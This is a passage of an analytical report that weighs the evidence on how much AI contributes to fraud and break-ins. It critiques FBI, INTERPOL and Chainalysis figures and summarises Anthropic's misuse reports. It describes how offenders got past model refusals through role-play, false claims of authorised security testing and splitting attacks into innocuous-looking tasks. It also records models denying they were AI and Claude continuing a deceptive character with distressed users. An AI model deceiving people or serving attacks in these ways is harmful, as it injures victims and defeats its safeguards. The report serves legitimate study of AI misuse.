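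The FBI makes a similar argument about investment fraud. Complaints mentioning AI account for $632 million of the more than $8 billion in losses, and the FBI concludes that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. That may be true, but the gap does not prove it, because the figures would look the same if most investment swindlers were not using AI.

The count could also be too high, because the FBI applies the tag to any complaint that mentions AI. Someone who invested in a fake fund that claimed to trade with AI would count, even if the scammers used no AI. So would someone who only suspected that a voice on the phone was cloned. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* described the $632 million as confirmed AI-assisted fraud, but the FBI says only that the complainants reported a connection with AI.

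Some of the complaints that mention AI may not be about criminals who used it. In copyright and counterfeiting, only 63 complaints mention AI, but they account for 38 per cent of that category's losses. Some of the people who filed them may have been objecting that an AI product had copied their work.

The FBI tags references to cryptocurrency in much the same way, and complaints with that tag account for 54 per cent of all losses. Victims know how they paid, so the cryptocurrency tag is probably much more complete than the AI tag. Comparing the two shares therefore does not show how much more cryptocurrency has contributed to fraud than AI has.

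### Losses before and after ChatGPT

Another approach is to check whether losses grew faster after language models became widely available. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so nearly all of that year's losses came before it. The table uses the FBI's yearly totals.

| Year | Reported losses | Increase on the year before | Percentage increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | | |
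| 2021 | $6.9 billion | $2.7 billion | 64% |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | $3.4 billion | 49% |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | $2.2 billion | 21% |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | $4.1 billion | 33% |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | $4.3 billion | 26% |

Losses grew by an average of 57 per cent a year from 2020 to 2022 and 27 per cent a year from 2022 to 2025. The earlier period includes the pandemic surge in online fraud, but growth before ChatGPT still averaged about 40 per cent a year when measured from 2018. The average yearly increase in dollars was slightly larger after 2022, at $3.5 billion compared with $3.1 billion in the two years before.

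Losses were already rising steeply before ChatGPT was released, which is good evidence that it did not cause computer crime to take off. This does not show that AI had no effect, because nobody knows how fast losses would have grown without it. If losses without AI had grown by 15 per cent a year after 2022, they would have reached $15.7 billion in 2025, and AI could be responsible for the other $5.2 billion. If they had continued to grow by 40 per cent a year, they would have reached $28.3 billion, and the same method would imply that AI had prevented $7.4 billion of losses.

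ChatGPT's release is also a poor starting date for criminal use. Hughes and colleagues found that forum members took up AI gradually, and many did not begin using it heavily for coding until 2026. An effect that built up slowly would be hard to see in six yearly totals.

If AI were driving the growth, losses should have risen most in the crimes where it helps most. The FBI's figures for people aged 60 and over allow a rough check. From 2024 to 2025, their reported losses from romance and similar fraud, which often depends on long conversations, rose by 50 per cent. Losses from investment fraud rose by 92 per cent, but losses from credit card and cheque fraud, where a chatbot seems less useful, rose by 113 per cent. Losses from fake technical support rose by only 6 per cent. More people gave their age in 2025, which inflates all these increases but distorts comparisons between crimes less.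 These figures show no clear sign that the crimes best suited to AI grew fastest, though one year's change is weak evidence.

A stronger test would compare the growth of fraud in countries with different languages. Before 2022, a foreign gang could find plenty of people to write passable English but far fewer to write Finnish or Hungarian. If chatbots removed that obstacle, fraud should have grown faster in Finland and Hungary than in Britain or the United States once chatbots could write Finnish and Hungarian well. Researchers would need several years of comparable surveys from each country and would have to allow for differences in banking rules and in how people pay.

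### How large AI's effect would have to be

How much of the growth AI caused depends on the share of losses that comes from frauds in which criminals used AI, and on how much less those frauds would have taken without it. Even a perfect count of AI use would not be enough to work this out, because many of the same frauds would have happened anyway.

Reported losses were about $10.6 billion higher in 2025 than in 2022, an increase equal to 51 per cent of the 2025 total. If criminals used AI in frauds that caused half of the 2025 losses, AI could not explain the whole increase, even if none of those frauds would have happened without it. If they used AI in every fraud, it could explain the whole increase only if it roughly doubled the amount they stole.

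More modest assumptions give a much smaller effect. If frauds that used AI caused half of the losses, and AI raised the takings from those frauds by a quarter, AI would account for about $2.1 billion of the 2025 losses, which is a fifth of the increase since 2022. The $893 million of losses reported in complaints that mention AI would explain only 8 per cent of the increase, even if none of that money would have been lost without AI.

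These calculations treat reported losses as true losses. They also leave out any savings from banks' use of AI to stop fraud. Such savings would make the effect of criminals' use of AI on their takings look smaller than it was.

### The claim that AI makes fraud 4.5 times more profitable

INTERPOL reported a much larger effect in an announcement of March 2026, which lists as a key finding that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times more profitable than traditional methods but gives no source. The full report, *Global Financial Fraud Threat Assessment* (2026), cites a Chainalysis blog post of 13 January for the figure. INTERPOL also gives the figure as a reason to expect AI-enabled fraud to expand.

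Chainalysis had measured something narrower, as its head of cyber threat intelligence explained to a US Senate committee the day after the post appeared (Burns Koven, 2026, *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven*). The company looked for scam operations that had visibly paid AI sellers in cryptocurrency. Many of these sellers were Chinese businesses on the messaging app Telegram that offered face-swapping software, deepfake tools and language models. Operations with such payments took in an average of $3.2 million each, about 4.5 times the $719,000 average for the others.

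Those amounts are revenue, and Chainalysis could not see most of the gangs' costs. If the average operation in the AI group spent $2.6 million on staff, tools and laundering, and the average operation in the other group spent $300,000, their profits would be $600,000 and $419,000, a ratio of about 1.4. With different costs, the profit ratio could also be higher than the revenue ratio of 4.5.

It is unclear who first described the difference in revenue as a difference in profit. Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses* reported a difference in revenue, but PYMNTS's *Chainalysis Says AI Scams Drove Crypto Fraud up 17% in 2025* attributed the claim about profitability to Chainalysis's post, so INTERPOL may have repeated the company's wording. But INTERPOL also extended the finding to AI-enhanced fraud in general, although the finding covered only cryptocurrency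 scams with visible payments to a particular group of sellers.

### Large gangs buy more tools

The more serious problem is that large, busy operations may be the most likely to buy AI tools. The AI group averaged 35.1 transfers a day and the others 3.89. Burns Koven reads this gap as a sign that AI lets scammers manage more victims at once. The Next Web goes further and describes "the same operation reaching more people and converting more of them". But Chainalysis compared different operations, not the same ones before and after they bought AI tools.

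The extra revenue does not seem to come from larger payments. Median daily revenue was $4,838 in the AI group and $518 in the other, or roughly $138 and $133 per transfer. The per-transfer figures are only a rough guide because they divide a median by an average. Burns Koven suggests that AI also makes the larger scams more persuasive, but these figures offer little support for that.

A large gang is also more likely to end up in the AI group by chance. Suppose one in a hundred payments from gangs to suppliers goes to an AI seller. A small gang that makes 10 payments has about a 10 per cent chance of paying an AI seller at least once, while a large gang that makes 100 has a 63 per cent chance. The AI group would then have a much higher average revenue than the other gangs, even if AI had no effect on revenue.

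Chainalysis may have traced some gangs more thoroughly than others, which could make the difference larger still. When the company has identified more of a gang's addresses, it can count more of the gang's revenue and see more of its purchases.

The company's results for other tools suggest that size matters a great deal. Burns Koven reports that scams using phishing kits, ready-made packages for imitating websites and stealing passwords, were 688 times more effective in dollar terms than regular scams. Scams that bought social media accounts in bulk were 238 times more effective. A kit alone seems unlikely to multiply a gang's income by 688. Successful gangs probably buy all of these things, so the ratio for AI sellers may also mostly reflect which gangs buy from them.

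The comparison may also understate AI's effect. Burns Koven says many scammers buy AI tools through ordinary payment channels, which Chainalysis cannot see, so they are counted in the group without links to AI sellers. If AI does increase takings, their presence there narrows the gap between the two groups.

Chainalysis has the kind of data that could separate the effect of AI from the effect of an operation's size. It could follow each operation before and after its first payment to an AI seller, and compare it with operations of the same size, age and type that had not yet bought AI. If takings rose soon after the purchase but did not rise over the same period in the comparison group, AI would be a likely cause. Chainalysis would still need to check that the buyers had not already been growing faster, because an expanding operation may buy AI for the same reason it hires more people.

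The sudden closure of a popular seller of AI tools would make an even better test, since the gangs would not have chosen when to lose the tool. If the seller's customers then made less money while similar gangs did not, the customers' size could not explain the drop. The test might fail because sellers in this market can quickly set up again. After Telegram removed some accounts belonging to Huione, a large marketplace for criminal services, its sellers carried on elsewhere largely uninterrupted.

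Complaints to the FBI offer a limited check on whether AI makes each victim lose more. In investment fraud, the average loss is about $145,000 when the complaint mentions AI, 24 per cent more than in other investment complaints. In romance and similar fraud, the average is lower when the complaint mentions AI, at about $30,000 compared with $40,000. Neither difference is close to 4.5 times, though a gang that uses AI could still earn far more by finding more victims.

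### Other figures quoted as evidence

Chainalysis also reported that cryptocurrency scams in which the offender impersonates an organisation or official grew by 1,400 per cent in 2025. The Next Web's headline linked the growth to AI, but one of the main examples has another explanation. A Chinese group posing as E-ZPass, an electronic toll system, texted millions of Americans. According to Burns Koven, the group used Lighthouse, a kit sold on Telegram with hundreds of templates for fake websites, tools for setting up web addresses and features for avoiding detection. Over 20 days, criminals used Lighthouse to create about 200,000 fraudulent sites aimed at people in at least 121 countries. Criminals can build that many sites from templates without a language model, and selling the templates is ordinary cybercrime-as-a-service.

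Total takings from cryptocurrency scams grew far more slowly than impersonation scams did. Chainalysis had identified at least $14 billion for 2025 and expected the figure to pass $17 billion, while scammers had received more than $12 billion in each of the past five years. Gangs may have switched from other methods to impersonation, or combined it with them, without increasing the total nearly as much.

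INTERPOL's figures are also hard to connect to AI. Police forces sent each other 54 per cent more fraud alerts through INTERPOL in 2025 than in 2024. INTERPOL's assessment treats this increase as a sign of better police cooperation in one place and of the scale of fraud in another. Both may be true, but the number of alerts is not enough to tell how much each contributed to the increase or how many of the frauds involved AI.

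INTERPOL based its forecast of a significant escalation on a survey of how member countries expected fraud to develop over the next three to five years. The options ranged from fraud disappearing to fraud increasing significantly, and countries also rated the harm they expected. The answers measure what police officers expect, informed by the cases they handle. The questions INTERPOL describes did not ask how much of any increase AI would cause.

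INTERPOL's assessment cites an August 2025 report by Anthropic for its claim that AI agents can run entire fraud schemes. The stages it lists, such as breaking into systems, choosing valuable data and calculating a ransom, belong to data theft followed by extortion. They do not include the weeks of conversation in a romance or investment scam. Extortion and ransomware together made up less than 1 per cent of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025, although the ransomware figure is incomplete. Even if an agent could carry out every stage on INTERPOL's list, that would not explain the growth in investment fraud.

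Burns Koven's testimony also contains some evidence that people still do much of the work. Since about 2022, income from scams that combine a false friendship or romance with a fake investment has fallen noticeably during the seven-day public holiday at Chinese New Year, even after Chainalysis adjusts for trends and seasons. Software can run through the holiday, so the drop suggests that human workers were away, though some of it could come from victims who were celebrating or money launderers who were away. If AI agents were replacing the workers, the drop should shrink from one New Year to the next, but the testimony does not show whether it has.

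## How much of a fraud AI can carry out

The workers whose New Year holiday seems to cut scammers' income spend most of their day writing messages, which language models can also do. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders from scam compounds, mostly in Southeast Asia. Of these, 115 were low-level workers, most of them trafficked by gangs, and the other 30 included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 per cent found victims and won their trust. The other 13 per cent managed the division, persuaded victims to invest, laundered the money and ran the computers.

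If AI did all the work of the 87 per cent of staff, the division would need about 39 people instead of 300. That would still be supervised AI crime, because a person would take over from the AI with each victim before any money changed hands. The figures come from a single division. A gang that reached many more victims would also need more people to take their money.

### Choosing whom to pursue

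Workers in the compounds start by contacting strangers, often by pretending to have texted a wrong number or by using a false dating profile. In the first few conversations, they have to find out the person's age, job, family background and investment experience. The team then drops people who have little money, reply rarely or keep expressing doubts.

AI can help sort possible victims. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a member of a Russian-speaking forum who used Claude to go through data stolen from infected computers. Claude grouped the websites each victim had visited and built a profile of their interests. Anthropic does not say whether anyone went on to defraud the people in those profiles.

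Cormac Herley, one of the two Microsoft researchers who criticised surveys of losses, explained in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012) why scammers send emails about West African riches that most readers find comical. Sending the emails costs almost nothing, but each reply begins a long exchange that a person has to conduct. An absurd story puts off sceptics, who would have taken up the scammer's time and paid nothing.

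Suppose a target has a chance p of paying, which would bring a net gain of G, and a wasted attempt costs C. The expected return from pursuing the target is pG − (1 − p)C, which is positive when p is greater than C/(G + C).

If G is $2,000 and a wasted attempt costs $20, mostly in labour, the threshold is 20/2,020, or about 1 per cent. If AI reduces the cost to $0.20, the threshold falls to 0.2/2,000.2, or about 0.01 per cent. The scammer can then afford to pursue someone with a 1 in 10,000 chance of paying.

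The number of victims would rise much less than the threshold falls. If 100,000 people answer a first message and 100 of them would eventually pay, a scammer who pursued everyone would lose about $1.8 million at $20 per wasted attempt, so he has to choose whom to pursue. In one of Herley's examples, the scammer gives each person a score. Nine times out of ten, someone who would pay scores higher than someone who wouldn't. The table applies that example to these numbers, assuming that scores follow a bell curve and that the scammer picks the most profitable cut-off.

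| Cost of a wasted attempt | Chance of success needed | Real victims pursued, out of 100 | Wasted attempts | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 1% | 36 | 1,500 | $42,000 |
| $0.20 | 0.01% | 99 | 64,000 | $184,000 |

A hundredfold fall in the cost of conversation less than triples the number of victims, because there were only 100 potential victims and the scammer was already pursuing the most obvious ones. The additional victims are people who had looked unpromising, such as a cautious widow who takes days to answer. Cheap conversation would therefore be most dangerous for people scammers now leave alone.

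Herley's calculation assumes a single scammer who knows how many victims there are, whereas real gangs compete for the same people. It counts someone as a real victim only if the scammer can extract the money, so a shortage of bank accounts reduces the number of victims however little the conversations cost. The formula also ignores the risk that wasted attempts bring, since 64,000 people could report the false profile instead of 1,500. If people became warier, the scammer would find far fewer victims. Herley found that when the share of real victims falls tenfold, the number a scammer finds can fall a thousandfold.

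The calculation suggests that scammers would be less selective if AI made conversations cheap. At $0.20 an attempt, the scammer could pursue all 100,000 people and still make about $180,000, and so would have little reason to choose among them. The gangs that Gressel and colleagues studied up to 2025 still chose their victims carefully. Either their conversations were still expensive, or something else, such as the number of specialists who could take the money, limited how many people they could defraud.

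### The first message

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), by Fred Heiding and colleagues, reports the best-known human trial of AI-written phishing. The researchers sent emails to 101 volunteers and recorded who clicked on a link. Of those who received ordinary spam, 12 per cent clicked. The rate was 54 per cent for emails that human experts had tailored to each person, and the same for emails that an AI system had researched and written by itself. When a person checked and improved the AI's work, the rate was 56 per cent.

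If the volunteers were divided roughly equally, each group had about 25 people, so the true rate for the AI emails could easily be 20 percentage points higher or lower. That is too imprecise to show whether AI was slightly better or worse than the experts. But AI was able to do both the research and the writing, as Brundage and colleagues had forecast, and its emails did far better than ordinary spam. The models have improved since. However, victims lose nothing just by clicking on a link, and many people who click would stop before typing a password or sending money.

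The first message matters less in romance scams, since a greeting sent to a wrong number takes little skill to write. Starting in late 2024, Gressel and colleagues interviewed 34 insiders. Fewer than 35 per cent described experiments with automation, including using a model to vary these greetings. All 34 said workers used ChatGPT every day, mainly to translate, polish their tone and draft replies that they copied into the chat.

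### Weeks of conversation

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether AI could keep up a false friendship without a human worker. They recruited volunteers, mainly from a university community, for what they described as a study of how people form relationships online. The 22 who finished texted each of two partners for at least 15 minutes a day over seven days. The volunteers believed both partners were human, but one was an AI agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The agent split its replies into short messages, added spelling mistakes and waited before answering. It started conversations when the volunteer had been silent for a while.

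The volunteers trusted the AI partner more, and the difference was statistically significant. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. About 46 per cent (roughly ten people) did so for the AI and 18 per cent (roughly four) for the human. Some volunteers had wondered whether the AI was human, but they accepted simple excuses, even after it forgot a name or introduced itself twice.

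This is good evidence that AI can sustain a false friendship for a week, but much weaker evidence that it is better at this than a professional scammer. The human partners had received only six hours of training and took part as part of their normal work. They also recommended a puzzle game, while the AI recommended a productivity tool, which some people may have found more useful. Ten of the 32 people who began the main trial dropped out. Those who stayed had agreed to chat every day, whereas a scammer's target can stop replying at any time.

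Real services have moved in the same direction. In August 2025 Anthropic reported on a Telegram bot, marketed to romance scammers, that had more than 10,000 monthly users. The bot wrote emotionally convincing replies and edited profile pictures, but a person still conducted each conversation, so these scams were AI-assisted crime.

A Chinese app company automated much more of its fraud, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). It built more than 20 dating apps, advertised them as fully human and used Claude to play most of the people on them. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI characters exchanged roughly 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 people, an average of up to 94 messages a person. No worker approved the characters' replies. The company instructed the characters never to admit to being automated, to deflect requests for photographs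 or video calls and to take each conversation through a fixed series of stages.

The company still needed people to make the apps believable. It mixed real profiles into the feed, about one for every three AI characters, and paid the people behind them to make live video calls and follow users on social media. These workers often wrote little themselves, because another AI model suggested three replies and they tapped one.

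This case shows that AI can hold deceptive conversations on a commercial scale without supervision. It is less clear how well the deception worked, because Anthropic could see the messages but does not report how much users spent or how many realised they were talking to software.

Guardrails are weak at this stage because the conversation looks harmless. Gressel and colleagues used an AI model to write 250 week-long romance-scam dialogues and ran them through three common moderation tools. The tools correctly identified none of them, and the few flags they raised were mistakes, such as classing an affectionate joke as harassment. When the researchers told models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to play a human character and then asked whether they were AI, the models denied it every time.

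These results from 2025 qualify the finding by Hughes and colleagues that guardrails obstruct offenders. An offender who wants an AI to play a charming stranger can describe the job as ordinary role-play, and so avoid the refusal that a request for malware would meet. In a few of the dating-app conversations that Anthropic sampled, including some where users mentioned serious illness or distress, Claude recognised in its reasoning that the situation was harmful but continued to play the character.

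### The price of a forced worker

Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that gangs still used trafficked workers for these conversations mainly because the workers cost less than AI. The study does not give these costs, but a rough calculation shows when the workers would be cheaper.

Suppose a forced worker handles 20 conversations and sends 50 messages a day in each, or 30,000 a month. If the gang spends $500 a month to feed, house and guard him, each message costs about 1.7 cents. A small AI model can write a short reply for less than that, at a fraction of a cent, but it has to process its instructions and the earlier conversation every time, so the cost per message rises as the relationship gets longer. More capable models also cost more.

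The insiders' claim is therefore plausible for an expensive model processing a long history, but doubtful for a cheap one. The dating-app company evidently found AI affordable in 2026. If it paid half a cent a message, its 2.36 million messages cost about $12,000, or less than 50 cents for each person the characters talked to. It bought access through resellers, so it may have paid a quite different amount.

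Gangs with compounds also have reasons to keep their workers even if AI is somewhat cheaper. They have already paid for the buildings and for protection from local officials, and dismissing a few workers would not recover that money. They also trap workers in debt by charging inflated prices for basic amenities, and one insider said the gang had billed him for "breathing seaside air".

Police raids could change this, since a gang can move software to another country more easily than a thousand captives. Gressel and colleagues think such pressure will make full automation inevitable, but they had no report of a gang that had fully automated trust-building. New businesses with no compound to maintain, like the dating-app company, may well automate first. In that case, the number of people in compounds would be a poor guide to how much fraud AI carries out.

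### The request for money

Once a victim trusts the worker, a senior specialist takes over. He introduces a fake trading site, which a gang can buy for a little over $200, and lets the victim make a small profit and withdraw real money. Then he presses for larger deposits. When the victim tries to withdraw those, the site displays an error or a notice of invented fees. All the insiders described this handover. Gangs use specialists because one mistake at this point can waste weeks of work, and they have the same reason not to give the task to an unreliable AI agent.

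AI may still do the job well, despite their caution. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm that had collected money for Save the Children. Nearly 2,900 people had a text conversation and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated, those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more on average, and those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more.

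The AI was more than three times as effective as the canvassers. That ratio is imprecise, because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, but the AI's lead was far too large to be due to chance. When the researchers offered participants another chance to donate about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect.

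Giving away part of a small bonus is very different from investing one's savings with a stranger. The AI's advantage may also have come partly from the speed and length of its answers. In separate experiments on political opinions, the AI answered in under a second with an average of 294 words, while elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters they had specially coached to compete with it.

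An AI that pretends to be a lonely stranger has to write at human speed to avoid giving itself away. It would still be about as persuasive as some of the world's best debaters, which should be enough for most scams. An AI that poses as the help desk of a fake trading site doesn't have to hide its speed, so it could keep its full advantage. It might not need accurate facts either, because participants in the opinion experiments were largely unable to tell true claims from false ones.

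Fraudsters can also use AI to imitate someone the victim already obeys. In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the chief financial officer. The employee suspected phishing but then joined a video call that seemed to include the chief financial officer and other colleagues. All of them were deepfakes. The employee made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million (about $25 million) to five bank accounts.

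Hong Kong police said the offenders had prepared the footage in advance from public recordings. The false colleagues gave instructions with little real discussion, and the offenders continued by message after the call. AI supplied the faces and voices that overcame the employee's doubts, but people appear to have planned the fraud, chosen the victim and arranged the accounts.

Live deepfakes are now common in romance scams. At least three quarters of the insiders interviewed from late 2024 described face-swapping and similar tools as part of daily operations, including for short calls to convince victims that a character was real. The software changes the face, but a worker still sits in front of the camera and answers questions. AI agents that could handle both the face and the conversation would remove one of the clearest jobs left for people in the trust-building stage.

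### Receiving the payment and cashing out

Software can already open some of the accounts that scammers need. Anthropic reported in 2026 that a Russian-speaking offender had automated much of the work of opening accounts at exchanges and online marketplaces. Bots filled in the forms, read the confirmation emails and handled identity checks, and a commercial service solved the puzzles meant to keep bots out. The offender stored the verified accounts for later use.

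Much of this is ordinary automation that does not need a language model, and Anthropic does not say how many accounts the system opened or whether any stolen money passed through them. Once it has an account, the gang still has to move the money before a bank or exchange freezes it. In the compounds, the people who arrange this are among the 13 per cent whose work insiders considered too important to automate.

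The dating-app company largely avoided the problem by charging users directly. Chatting used up an allowance, and users bought coins to refill it. The apps could also send payments to outside processors through a feature the company could hide while app stores were reviewing the apps. Each purchase would probably have looked like ordinary app spending to the user's bank.

That makes this the closest case to a complete fraud by AI. The characters attracted users and kept them talking, and the app took the money, with no employee taking part in most conversations. People still had to build the apps, get them past the reviewers and collect the income. The method also limits how much the company can take from each victim, since few people would spend their life savings on coins. AI may therefore take over frauds that collect many small payments well before investment scams, where the average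 loss reported to the FBI exceeds $100,000.

### Stolen card and bank data

To commit fraud with stolen cards, an offender obtains the card data, checks which cards still work, sells or uses them, and turns the proceeds into money. AI has been most useful for building the software that does the first three steps.

In 2025 Anthropic found that a Spanish-speaking offender had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to improve an invitation-only shop that checked and resold stolen cards in bulk. The software switched between three card-checking services when one failed and spaced out its requests to avoid attention. Anthropic thought this would normally have required a team of skilled developers. The finished software could check cards without further help from AI, so AI mainly reduced the programming work.

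The 2026 report describes the larger business of a French-speaking offender, whom Anthropic suspects of links to the data-theft group ShinyHunters. He downloaded 1.8 million Android apps, searched them automatically for passwords and access keys that developers had left inside, and used what he found to break into companies. He also ran a shop that sold stolen card records with the cardholders' personal details and an interactive map of their addresses. The wider group took millions of card records in one break-in at a technology provider.

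Thieves who steal more data do not earn proportionately more. In *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, Herley explained that banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud. Thieves therefore rely on money mules to send the money on in a form the bank cannot recall, and each mule is useful only once or twice. Herley concluded that the supply of mules, not passwords, limits how much thieves can steal. He cited reports that stolen bank credentials sold for a fraction of a penny per dollar in the account. At that rate, the password to an account holding $5,000 would cost less than $50.

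Those prices are more than a decade old, and cryptocurrency has since given thieves other ways to move money. But a low price for stolen data would still suggest that the data is harder to use than to steal, and a thief who doubled his stock of passwords with an AI agent would probably drive the price down further. In the computer intrusions that Anthropic reviewed in 2026, agents sometimes worked for hours or days with little supervision, but people were still heavily involved in deciding how to make money from what the agents had stolen.

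## How much of a break-in AI can carry out

AI agents have done a larger share of the work in some break-ins than in most frauds on record, probably because software is easier to deal with than people. A password either works or fails, and an agent that guesses wrong can usually try something else without having to explain the mistake. But people still chose the victims in the documented cases.

### From the first foothold to the ransom

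Suppose a gang attacks a company that runs payrolls for other firms. The crime has four main stages.

1. Finding a way in. The gang uses a flaw the company has not fixed, or an employee's stolen password.
2. Moving through the network. The first machine rarely holds much of value, so the intruder collects more passwords and works towards the payroll records.
3. Taking data. The intruder copies the records, and may also scramble the originals.
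4. Extortion. The gang threatens to publish the records, names a price, negotiates and collects the money.

Spies go through only the first three stages, because they have no ransom to negotiate and no money to launder. Even a fully automated espionage campaign would therefore not show that software on its own could profit from break-ins.

Most offenders use AI before the break-in starts. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. About 67 per cent had used Claude to write malware, but only 54 accounts (6.5 per cent) had used it to move through a victim's network. Four in five had used the coding agent Claude Code, so most offenders who had an agent did not use it to move through a network.

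The analysts also gave each account a risk score, based on the offender, how much the model contributed and the actual or possible harm. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also chose accounts whose activity they could describe in detail, and these are unlikely to be typical of all misuse.

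### Seventeen victims in about a month

The first well-documented extortion campaign in which an AI agent ran the commands became public in August 2025. Anthropic reported that, in about a month, a single offender had used Claude Code against at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. He gave Claude Code standing instructions that described his preferred methods and falsely presented him as an authorised security tester.

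Claude scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, helped with the break-ins and sorted the stolen files. It then read victims' financial records to work out what they could pay, and wrote ransom notes that appeared when their computers started up. The offender threatened to publish the stolen files unless the victim paid between $75,000 and $500,000 in bitcoin, usually within two or three days. He did not encrypt any files. Claude also drew up alternatives to the ransom, such as selling the data or blackmailing people named in it.

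In August Anthropic wrote that Claude made strategic as well as tactical decisions, but three months later it wrote that people had remained "very much in the loop" and directed the work. Under the later description, this was supervised AI crime. Seventeen demands in that range would total between $1.3 million and $8.5 million, but Anthropic does not report that anyone paid.

### The espionage campaign known as GTG-1002

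In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The group attacked about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

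A human operator entered each target into software built for the campaign. The software divided the attack into small tasks that each looked ordinary alone, and passed them to several copies of Claude Code. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. They stepped in to approve the move from scouting a network to attacking it, the use of stolen passwords to go deeper into the network, and the choice of data to take.

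Anthropic gives two examples of how Claude and people divided the work. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes checking its findings and approving the attack. In the other, Claude took two to six hours to copy and sort a database, and a person took five to twenty minutes to review the results. People therefore accounted for 1 to 14 per cent of the time, which is roughly consistent with the overall estimate.

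These times leave out the work of building the software. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called this the hardest part of the operation. If two programmers spent three months on the software, or about 1,000 hours, and the group used it for 30 attacks, that would add about 33 hours of human work to each attack. People would have done most of the work, measured in hours. If the group used it for 1,000 attacks, it would add only an hour to each.

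Klein estimated that the campaign would have needed about ten people without Claude, but said it still needed a human operator. One reason was that Claude made things up. It claimed to have found passwords that did not work, and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. Someone with enough skill to recognise these mistakes had to check the results.

### What the critics disputed

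Several security specialists doubted that the attackers had got so much out of Claude. Dan Tentler, the founder of a security company, asked why models should obey attackers when they so often refuse or frustrate everyone else, according to Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025). Part of the answer is the attackers' false story that they were doing security testing. University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* reports that Claude Code bluntly refused its writer's request for a hacking program, but notes that people have used role-play to get round such refusals since the first days of ChatGPT.

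Ars Technica also questioned the value of automation that succeeded against so few targets, and asked whether people using ordinary methods would have got into more. Nobody can tell without a comparable campaign run by hand. A low success rate matters less when each attempt takes little effort, as it does for a scammer who can easily keep up conversations with unpromising victims, but it matters more to a spy who needs to get into one particular ministry.

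The independent researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that the attackers had used familiar tools and that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other defenders look for the same intruder. Klein replied that the company had shared the indicators privately. CyberScoop reported that Jen Easterly, a former head of the American cyber defence agency CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the campaign but wanted to know how often people had intervened and which tasks ordinary software could have done just as well.

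Others questioned the company's motives. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes the security researcher Daniel Card, who called the announcement "a marketing stunt". The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told an American senator he was being manipulated by people who wanted to shape regulation in their own favour.

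The demand for technical traces was reasonable, but traces would settle only part of the dispute. Investigators can use them to confirm a break-in and identify the tools used, but can seldom tell from them whether a person or an agent chose each command. Anthropic has the conversation logs that could show this. It also says it used the volume and speed of requests to estimate the AI's share, which could inflate the figure because software may make hundreds of requests where a skilled person would make one. The figure of 80 to 90 per cent is therefore Anthropic's own rough estimate, which nobody outside the company has checked.

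### Criminal break-ins in 2026

Anthropic's next major set of cases, published in September 2026, covers several unconnected groups. The table, based on Anthropic's descriptions, shows how agents and people divided the work. Agents completed some stages by themselves, but none of these operations is clearly delegated crime from start to finish.

| Offenders | What AI agents did | What people still did |
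|---|---|---|
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data-theft group | Tested stolen passwords, explored networks and copied data | Set general goals and decided how to make money from the data |
| A Russian-speaking criminal (GTG-50020) | Searched websites for flaws and exploited them, in part without supervision | Drew up the targets and demanded payment |
| A French-speaking political activist (GTG-50029) | Scouted sites, reviewed code and checked one another's findings | Chose the victims and published their data |
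| A Russian espionage group (GTG-20006) | Repaired malware, ran phishing campaigns and copied mail | Made each decision about whom to target |
| A Chinese-speaking espionage group (GTG-10007) | Looked for software flaws and scouted networks while the operators were away | Reviewed the results and carried on the intrusions |

The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates came closest to delegating the first three stages. One of them broke into a software provider and used that access to take data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same offender collected more than 2,100 sets of login credentials from over 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another intrusion, an offender went from one stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. The offenders often didn't understand the networks they were in. They gave the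 agent a goal, such as finding customer data, and let it work out how.

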